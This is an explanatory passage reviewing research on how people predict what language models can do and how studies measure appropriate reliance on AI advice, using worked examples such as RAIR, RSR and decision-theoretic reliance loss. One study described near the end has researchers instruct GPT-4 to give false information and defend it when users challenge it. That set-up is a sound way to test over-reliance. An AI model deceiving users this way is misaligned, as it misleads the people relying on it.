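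Users could easily predict which tasks a model can do if models failed at whatever people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models fail this way, using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities, answered science questions and edited or rearranged information. The researchers surveyed people about how hard such questions were, and used the replies to score each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it.

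Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, so human expectations are a useful guide to where models fail. But the models were rarely reliable on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60 percent of the easiest questions right, after allowing for guesses on the science test. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It was almost perfect on easy science questions, but not on easy anagrams or easy questions about cities. A user who gave the models only easy tasks would have encountered fewer errors, but would have been less likely to check for them.

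These models had no tools and did not reason at length before answering, so current models may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures still occurred, but not how often.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) compared people's forecasts directly with a model's results. The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to human volunteers and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, and its errors were unrelated to how many people had failed a problem. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but their questions covered a much wider range of difficulty, including sums with 100-digit numbers. Difficulty may predict errors across a wide range but not within a narrow one.

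Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's performance and 222 to forecast that of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, forecasts were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have realised that ChatGPT was different, but they still relied on how hard a problem was for people when they should have ignored it. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

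Projection also affects what people learn from a model's mistake. Participants lowered their expectations more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. This would be reasonable for a person, since someone who cannot do simple sums probably cannot do algebra either, but it was misleading for ChatGPT, because its failure on an easy problem was no more informative about its performance on other problems than failure on a hard one.

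The same thing happened outside mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. Half the parents saw mistakes that a person might make, comparable to explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give, comparable to recommending a brand of baby food. Afterwards, 49 percent of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of the second. The chatbot was usually helpful, so the stranger mistakes discouraged some parents from using a good source.

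A public game gives a rougher idea of how well people forecast. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), Nicholas Carlini asks players how likely GPT-4 was at launch to get each of 28 questions right. The questions include naming the capital of France, choosing a chess move and playing Wordle. The game scores players by log loss, which is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability they gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a player who always says 50 percent scores 0.69.

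Carlini's published averages for other players are better than 0.69, the score for always answering 50 percent, on only two of the 28 questions, the capital of France and an integral. The average across all 28 is 1.40. Players could still have been right more than half the time, because log loss punishes overconfidence severely. Someone who says 99 percent every time and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.93. The players were also volunteers, and a small set of puzzles is not typical of what people ask a chatbot to do. The game suggests that people were far too sure of their forecasts in 2023, but it cannot show how well they would forecast a current model's performance on ordinary work.

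### Whether experience improves forecasts

Users of a general-purpose chatbot have to learn its strengths one type of task at a time. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) simulated this with 240 people and an AI system that was right 30 percent of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the system answer, then learned the correct answer and estimated the system's chance of being right next time.

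They did learn, but slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this case it gives

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n* is how firmly the person held their original belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. If someone starts at 80 percent with an *n* of 4, one wrong answer should lower their belief by 0.8 ÷ 5, or 16 percentage points, to 64 percent. Participants changed their beliefs by about half as much as the formula required, which would leave this person at 72 percent.

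Biswas and colleagues worked out *n* by asking participants beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their minds. People probably don't predict this very accurately, and errors in *n* could make the participants' learning look slower than it was.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task believing the system was 10 points more accurate began the next about 3 points more optimistic. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated, but participants had no way of knowing that, and with real models, success at one task is often some evidence of success at another. Carryover is harmful when people generalize too much or fail to correct the beliefs they carried over. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the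 contrary.

Participants were more likely to let the system answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability. Outside the laboratory, this can make people slower to correct a mistaken forecast of what a system can do. If Ruth decides that her chatbot is bad at travel planning, she will stop using it to plan trips and won't find out if it improves.

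Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants still chose badly between a person and an AI system after 60 decisions with feedback. Participants picked one of the two to solve each mathematics problem, then learned whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to pick a person for easy problems and the AI system for hard ones.

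When the AI system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants found the best policy and 34 percent chose AI for everything. When the researchers presented the same system as an impersonal "black box", 73 percent found the best policy and 15 percent chose AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is still a reason to test forecasts with the interface that users will see.

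Experts in a familiar setting did better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1. In one part of the game, an agent could answer for its team without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game, so they had to predict whether it would help more than hurt.

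Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and these teams achieved 79 percent of the largest possible gain. But only 9 percent of the mutings came at the best moment, and 73 percent came too late, often after the agent had already lost points. In another part of the game, the same players saw two agents' answers before choosing. When the agents disagreed, the rate at which players picked the right one rose with practice from 27 to 75 percent.

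The 9 percent figure makes the players look worse at forecasting than they were. Gor and colleagues defined the best moment using the upcoming questions and the agents' answers to them, which no team could have known. A fairer test would compare each decision with the best one the team could have made on the evidence it had seen. By that standard, muting an agent after its second bad answer might be sensible, even if muting it before the first would have saved more points.

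## Measuring whether users rely on a model when they should

Ruth can judge her chatbot accurately and still act on its worst answers, for example when she is in a hurry. To find out whether the chatbot leaves her better off, researchers have to observe her decisions and compare them with the ones she would have made alone.

Reports of real mistakes cannot replace such experiments. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three LLMs to search 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database for cases in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checks. The number of such cases rose as the use of AI spread. But people rarely report that they followed good advice or caught a wrong answer, so the database cannot show how often users correctly decide whether to rely on AI.

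### Deciding before and after the advice

Most experiments on reliance use a procedure from older research on how people take advice from one another. Psychologists call the person who decides the judge, the source of advice the advisor, and the arrangement a judge-advisor system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it to define two measures of reliance on AI. Each question has three steps:

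1. The participant answers without help.
2. The participant sees the AI system's answer.
3. The participant answers again, either keeping or changing the original answer.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, made a prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read the AI system's prediction and explanation, and had to select the features that the explanation highlighted to prove that they had read it. Finally, they made another prediction and rated their confidence again. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people logical reasoning questions. They blocked the submit button for the first 30 seconds and paid 10p for each correct decision, so participants had time and a reason to think.

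The first answer matters because agreement can be a coincidence. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth not to change her watch in Phoenix, and she then gives the same answer. A researcher who recorded only her final answer couldn't tell whether the chatbot persuaded her or she already knew. When the shared answer is wrong, the researcher couldn't tell whether the chatbot misled her or she would have made the same mistake alone, a difference that Schemmer and colleagues think is especially important ethically. Comparison with a separate group that answers without AI would show how much the advice changes accuracy on average, but not which decisions it changed.

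Asking users for a first answer may also change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure. Outside the laboratory, people can read a chatbot's answer before they have formed their own. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues used asking for an answer before the advice as one of three ways to reduce over-reliance. These methods worked better than simple explanations of the advice. The judge-advisor procedure may therefore make users look more careful than they are in daily life. To check, a researcher can show a second group the advice at the start and compare the two groups' final accuracy.

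### Agreement, switching and relative reliance

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given fare includes a cabin bag. The user never changes an answer when the AI system gives the same one.

| Before the advice | Questions | What the user does after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Adopts the AI's answer in 24 |
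| Only the user right | 10 | Adopts the AI's answer in 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer |

Alone, the user would get 60 right and the AI system 80. With the advice, the user gets 50 + 24 + 3 = 77 right. The table below applies the usual measures to this result, in the form He and colleagues give them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 91 ÷ 100 = 0.91 |
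| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 31 ÷ 40 = 0.78 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ questions that only the AI had right | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ questions that only the user had right | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 27 ÷ 40 = 0.68 |

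The agreement fraction of 0.91 includes 60 questions on which the user and the AI system already agreed, so it doesn't by itself show heavy reliance. The switch fraction leaves those questions out, but doesn't show whether the user was right to switch. RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, do show this, but they are only useful together. Someone who always follows the AI system has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin over each disagreement would average 0.5 on both.

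In all three cases, RAIR and RSR add up to 1, so only a sum above 1 suggests that a user can tell good advice from bad. When the user in the example disagreed with the model, they adopted 80 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones, which gives a sum of 1.10. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. A researcher who looked only at RAIR would have recommended the examples without noticing that people who saw them gave up their own right answers more often than people who saw no explanation.

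RSR can also be based on very few decisions. The 0.30 in the example comes from ten, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.60. He and colleagues gave participants questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two, so one person's RSR for a batch depended on at most two decisions. It could not be calculated for someone who had first answered both of those questions wrong. Pooling many people's decisions solves this problem but makes groups harder to compare. A group with more knowledge starts with more right answers, so its RSR covers different, and probably harder, questions than a weaker group's.

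When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth expects a taxi to cost $30, a chatbot estimates $50, and she settles on $38. She has moved $8 of the $20 between her estimate and the chatbot's, so the weight she gave its advice is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it gives 1. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.38 for advice from what the study calls enterprise AI.

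The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If Ruth had started at $49 and moved to $51, the weight would be 2, and if she had started at the advised $50, it would be undefined. The measure also doesn't show whether she was right to give the advice that much weight. If the fare turned out to be $32, Ruth would have done better to keep her own estimate.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

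Researchers agree that people should follow good advice and reject bad advice, but they count failures differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance across 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour.

The *traditional view*, found in ten of the studies, compares the user's final answer with the AI system's advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, regardless of the user's first answer. The *appropriateness view*, also found in ten studies, comes from Schemmer and colleagues and counts only the questions on which the user and the AI system first disagreed and one of them was right. The *dominance view*, found in two studies, comes from Cabitza and colleagues and is based on whether the AI system's influence on the user was beneficial or detrimental. The table shows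 how each view labels the eight possible sequences of right and wrong answers, and how often each sequence occurs in the example.

| User first | AI | User finally | Number | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
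| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
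| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The choice of view can greatly change the result. On the traditional view, the user over-relied on 17 of the 20 questions that the AI system got wrong, or 85 percent. On the appropriateness view, the user over-relied on 7 of 10, or 70 percent. Raees and Papangelis's own formula divides the same 7 by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 18 percent. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance of 18 and 85 percent for the same behaviour. Researchers could avoid this by publishing the count for each of the eight rows, so that readers could calculate whichever measure they needed. Formulas are also worth checking before copying, since the review's appendix swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight of advice.

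The main disagreement is about the ten questions that both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI system or on their own judgement, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also warns that reliance cannot be inferred from these cases. But wrong advice that confirms a mistake may still do harm, for example by making Ruth so sure of a baggage rule that she doesn't check it. Asking users how confident they are before and after the advice can reveal some of this harm.

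Raees and Papangelis also found that the studies mostly tested people and systems unlike those of greatest interest. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About seven simulated the AI system. Simulation lets researchers choose where the errors fall, but those errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. Most of the real models listed in the review are classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather than chatbots. These studies are therefore more useful for learning how to measure reliance than for estimating how much a nurse or a lawyer relies on an LLM.

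### Bad luck and bad judgement

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. If a user follows advice of a kind that is right 96 percent of the time, but it is wrong this time, the usual measures record over-reliance even though the user made the best choice available.

Judging reliance by outcomes can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The user in the example scored 77 but would have scored 80 by always following the AI system, which suggests too little reliance. Yet 17 of the user's 23 wrong answers matched wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance.

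Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a user follows the AI system from how well the user chooses when to follow it. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that the user adopts the system's answer when the two disagree. In the example, it is 31 ÷ 40, or 77.5 percent. They then compare the user with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often each source is right in each kind of case, and always chooses the source more likely to be right.

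To see how this works, suppose some of the AI system's answers quote the airline's rules and others don't. This visible feature divides the 40 disagreements into two groups:

| AI's answer | Disagreements | AI right | User right | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the rules | 25 | 24 | 1 | AI |
| Doesn't quote them | 15 | 6 | 9 | User |

The rational decision-maker would adopt the AI system's answer in the 25 disagreements where it quotes the rules and keep the user's answer in the other 15. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5 percent. Guo and colleagues' method now needs four scores:

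- The **baseline** is 80, the better of always following the AI system (80) and always following the user (60).
- The **benchmark** is the rational decision-maker's score, 50 + 24 + 9 = 83.
- The **same-reliance benchmark** is what the rational decision-maker would score if forced to adopt the AI system's answer as often as the user did, 31 times. The best way to do this is to adopt it in all 25 cases that quote the rules and in any 6 of the other 15. The expected score is 50 + 24 + 6 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 81.8.
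- The **behaviour** is the user's actual score, 77.

The benchmark exceeds the baseline by 3, which is the most that combining the two sources could add. Guo and colleagues divide the user's losses by this amount:

reliance loss = (benchmark − same-reliance benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (83 − 81.8) ÷ 3 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (same-reliance benchmark − behaviour) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (81.8 − 77) ÷ 3 = 1.6

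The user over-relies on the AI system, since 77.5 percent is more than 62.5 percent, but this accounts for only 1.2 of the 6 right answers by which the user falls short of the benchmark. The user lost the other 4.8 by following the AI system on the wrong questions. The two normalized losses add up to 2, and any total above 1 means that the user would have done better by always following the stronger source.

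A general warning to trust the AI system less could make matters worse. If the user adopted its answer in exactly 25 disagreements chosen at random, the reliance level would be perfect and the expected score would be 50 + 25 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.25 = 72.5. Telling the user that answers quoting the rules are nearly always right would help more.

The example also shows that perfect RAIR and RSR may be the wrong targets. The rational decision-maker has an RSR of 0.90 but a RAIR of 0.80, the same as the user's. Anyone who used the visible feature to raise that RAIR would expect to get more answers wrong overall.

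Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had found that explaining an AI system's answers did not help people with law school admission questions, and suspected that the explanations made people rely on the system too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it too much, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the performance loss came instead from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

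In another study, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, which left participants almost no chance to improve on the system. The third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants' reliance was closer to the appropriate level when they answered before seeing the advice than when they saw it at the start, though their discrimination loss was slightly higher. This is further evidence that the judge-advisor procedure can change the reliance it measures.

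In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not clearly differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, people can make more good decisions simply by following it more often.

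### What the method must assume

The method requires users to form their own answer and also consider the AI system's. If someone clicks through the first step, the researcher will mistake a careless guess for that person's unaided judgement. The method also treats each final decision as a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. Both RAIR and RSR require a known right answer so that the researcher can score each decision, which rules out many of the things people ask chatbots.

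The hardest assumption is about what the rational decision-maker can see. If the researcher overlooks whether answers quote the rules, the best policy is to always follow the AI system. The benchmark then falls to 80, the same as the baseline, and the formulas divide by zero. If the researcher instead treats every question as unique, the data contain only one outcome for each, so the rational decision-maker in effect knows which source was right and the benchmark rises to 90.

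This problem is serious for LLMs because almost every piece of text is unique. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. Treating every case as unique gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, software groups similar cases, and the researcher checks the result on data the software has not seen. With the upper limit of 90 in the example, the reliance loss is 0.1 and the discrimination loss is 1.2. The main conclusion stays the same, but the sizes of the losses change, so a study should report both limits.

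The rational decision-maker also knows that answers quoting the rules are right 24 times in 25. A participant who never learns the correct answers can't discover this, so a large discrimination loss doesn't prove that users were careless. They may have lacked information about the AI system or misjudged themselves. He and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own scores relied less on the AI system than people who judged themselves accurately. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes helped them assess themselves more accurately, but did not significantly improve appropriate reliance overall. Appropriate reliance got worse among people who had underestimated themselves, possibly because they now thought they were better than the system.

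### A game that hides the answer

An early method for LLMs left out the first answer. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia game in which participants saw a question and only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, for no points. Participants could therefore respond only to the question and the wording. The researchers took the phrases from nine models now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and recruited 50 people for each of three experiments.

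In one experiment, participants played with two agents. One sounded either very sure or fairly sure, and the other either fairly sure or unsure. Participants relied on the "fairly sure" phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the less confident agent. For "I'm pretty sure it's…", the difference was 20 points. Yet participants rated the less confident agent as less competent, and only 40 percent were willing to work with it again, compared with 74 percent for the other. How much people rely on the same words can therefore depend on how a model usually talks, even if its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated.

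Reliance also varied by subject. When the agent sounded fairly sure, participants relied on it for 58.5 percent of college mathematics questions and 49.6 percent of law questions. The greeting "I'm happy to help!" had a much smaller effect, raising reliance by 2.9 points, although it made the agent seem far warmer.

The game isolates the effect of wording well, but it cannot show whether people rely on a model when they should. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how often participants relied on the agents, without comparing reliance on right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, people can also read the answer and may notice if it is absurd. Participants knew their points did not affect their pay, so they risked very little, and Jacovi and colleagues would question whether the game involved trust.

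### When the advice is a conversation

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to ordinary use by letting people talk to an LLM between their two answers. Each of 192 participants received four difficult two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer and the probability that it was right, questioned the model freely, and could then revise both. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. It was a GPT model from 2023, but the paper gives its name as GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5 in another.

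Participants' accuracy was 0.55 before the conversation and 0.71 after it, compared with 0.75 for the model alone. The model helped them a lot, but they would have done better by copying its original answers, so they fell short of the baseline in Guo and colleagues' terms.

The participants could somewhat tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. They ended up with the right answer to 72 (38 percent) of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. But their overall accuracy implies that they got only about 82 percent of the other questions right, whereas copying the model would have given them 100 percent. There were three times as many of these questions, so the participants got fewer right overall than if they had always copied the model's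 original answer.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the others, but the two groups' improvement did not differ reliably. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's original answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but their stated probabilities were less accurate, as measured by the Brier score.

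Conversations also make it harder to say what the advice was. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself later. A researcher who compared final answers only with the model's original answer would count these participants as rejecting bad advice, when they had accepted good advice. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both. To calculate RAIR and RSR from conversations, researchers need to record which answer the model supported in each one, and probably to exclude those in which it switched answers.

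In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 also gave guidance on checking its claims.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people were less likely to answer factual exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the model when they didn't, a strategy that can beat the model alone only while people know things that the model doesn't.

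As models improve, there are fewer questions that only the user gets right. In the 100-question example, there were 10. If a better model got 8 of those right too, RSR would be calculated from only two decisions, and even perfect judgement could add only two right answers to the model's score. To measure whether users can still catch a strong model's mistakes, researchers have to include many more questions that the model gets wrong than users would normally meet. They also need to report final accuracy separately for the questions the model got right and wrong, because the overall figure would make the model look less reliable than it is.

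## Measuring trust in open-ended and everyday use

Many requests to chatbots have no single answer to accept or reject. A user might spend half an hour planning a holiday with one, or ask it whether to move to Phoenix for a new job. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures such as the switch fraction and RAIR, which count how often users adopt an AI system's answer, work poorly for such uses.

One reason is that a long conversation has no clear point of decision. The chatbot's first reply may shape which neighbourhoods Ruth considers well before she chooses one, so a researcher has no clear before and after to compare. Another is that a long text can be partly right, and Ruth may follow one paragraph and ignore the next. She may also find the chatbot's argument for moving convincing but stay where she is, and it is unclear whether that counts as relying on it. Researchers also have no set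 of correct answers against which to check advice about a job.

### Measures for long texts and conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a text users keep, which claims they accept, what they check, how they respond to errors the researcher plants, and what later happens to the users. The same behaviour can look very different depending on the measure.

Suppose Ruth asks her chatbot to draft a one-page guide for colleagues flying to Phoenix. The 200-word draft makes ten claims, seven true and three false. Ruth looks up one claim, finds that it is false and deletes it. She also deletes the true statement that Phoenix and Los Angeles keep the same time in July, because she remembers otherwise. She sends the other eight claims, two of which are false.

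| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Words deleted, added or replaced ÷ words in the longer version | 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20 |
| True claims accepted | True claims kept ÷ all true claims | 6 ÷ 7 = 86% |
| False claims accepted | False claims kept ÷ all false claims | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Checking | Claims looked up ÷ all claims | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |

The edit distance measures how much of the draft Ruth kept, which was most of it, but not whether she should have kept it, and it can be misleading. If she had corrected a bag fee by changing one number, the distance would have been only 0.005, even though that correction might have mattered more than anything else she did. She could also have produced a large distance by rewording every sentence while keeping all ten claims, and she would still have relied on the chatbot completely.

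Counting claims is more informative. Ruth accepted true claims somewhat more often than false ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. One draft is far too little to judge her by, so a researcher would need to combine many drafts. Someone also has to divide each draft into claims and check which are true. Ruth may also have already known some of the claims she kept.

The checking rate can reveal a risk that the other measures miss. Ruth looked up none of the eight claims she sent. If all eight had been true, the guide would have been accurate only by luck. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest recording whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions. These records are incomplete because Ruth could open a page without reading it or recognise an error without looking anything up.

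If researchers plant false claims in a model's answers, they don't have to search for errors afterwards, and they have enough errors to study even when the model is rarely wrong. As with simulated AI systems, though, the planted errors may not be typical of those a real model makes.

Later outcomes show which errors mattered. One of Ruth's false claims might give the wrong bag fee and cost a colleague $40, while the other gives the wrong closing time for a café that nobody visits. Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted:

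- **Appropriate reliance** is relying on the model and getting the desired outcome.
- **Over-reliance** is relying on it and not getting that outcome.
- **Under-reliance** is not relying on it and failing, when relying on it would have brought success.

Unlike the older measures, these definitions can cover personal advice, but both can count bad luck as over-reliance. If Ruth moves to Phoenix on good advice and her employer closes a year later, she has over-relied by these definitions. Under-reliance is even harder to establish, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened if someone who ignored the advice had followed it. They could estimate the average effect of access to the chatbot by giving it to a random half of a group and following everyone for some months.

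### Behavioural signs of over-reliance

Counting accepted errors identifies over-reliance only after the work is finished. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of it in how people used the mouse and keyboard. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to give false information and defend it when challenged. There were three tasks, each with a 15-minute limit:

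- **Ranking survival items.** Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert, once with the model and once without. Over-reliance was how much further their ranking was from the experts' when they had the model's help.
- **Summarising an article.** The model's version of a 700-word article about sneezing contained 11 planted errors. For example, it said that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particulates. Over-reliance was the share of the errors that ended up in a participant's summary.
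- **Planning a trip to Copenhagen.** The researchers planted 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices, and participants could search the web. They measured over-reliance in the same way as for the summary.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Software cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Liu and colleagues then looked for groups with unusually high or low over-reliance scores, and found five patterns.

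| Task | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by editing |
| Summary and trip | No matching pattern | Reading the task carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Returning to the model's answer for each item | Reading the answer once, then ranking the items alone |
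| Summary | Scrolling quickly and pasting long passages | Making small corrections at particular places |
| Ranking | Pausing, questioning the model, then accepting its answer | No matching pattern |

The last row shows why not every follow-up question should be treated as a check. One participant challenged the model's ranking and reported that it "convinced me". Questioning a model does not replace consulting another source if the model defends its errors.

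The software found 154 groups of similar behaviour. Only 54 had similar over-reliance scores in both the data used to find them and separate test data, and 18 of those were clearly linked to high or low over-reliance. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model, so they do not report how often such behaviour correctly identifies over-reliant users or raises false alarms.

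The evidence for the patterns is also weaker than the number of recorded stretches suggests. Each stretch began one second after the previous one began, so neighbouring stretches were nearly identical, and all of a participant's stretches in a task had the same over-reliance score. One person's habit could therefore look like many separate observations. Four of the five patterns appeared in only one task. In the summary and trip tasks, someone who wrote very little would have repeated few errors and so looked careful.

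Liu and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the behaviour, such as time pressure, low motivation and not knowing that models make things up. Frequent pasting may justify reminding someone to check, but it would be poor grounds for judging an employee.

### Tracking the gap during use

Another approach is to estimate both sides of the comparison while someone is using a chatbot. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype that does this after each exchange. It calculates

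gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the chatbot warns the user to check its output carefully. If the gap is equally far below zero, the chatbot says that it generally performs well and that the user can rely on it. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so that the system would react soonest where they thought the risk was highest.

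The estimate of human trust starts with a questionnaire. Users accept or reject each answer and rate its reliability and predictability, their self-confidence, and how critical the task is. The decision to accept or reject has a weight of about 85 percent, and the ratings make up the rest.

The estimate of machine trustworthiness starts with the model's score on a general exam-style benchmark. A researcher watching the session then records events, such as a planted flaw or a correction, and judges how serious each one is. The system divides its belief into three parts that add up to 1: trustworthy, untrustworthy and undecided. The estimate is

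machine trustworthiness = trustworthy part + ½ × undecided part

At the start, this was 0.85 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.925. When a new event conflicts with earlier evidence, the system divides the conflicting belief between the two sides, so a long good record does not completely hide a serious fault.

Ding and colleagues tested the prototype with 15 people over a total of 144 exchanges. All 15 began in "under-trust", because their trust averaged 0.658 on the questionnaire and the model scored 0.925 on the benchmark. This is weak evidence about the participants, since ratings and test scores have different units even when they are put on the same scale.

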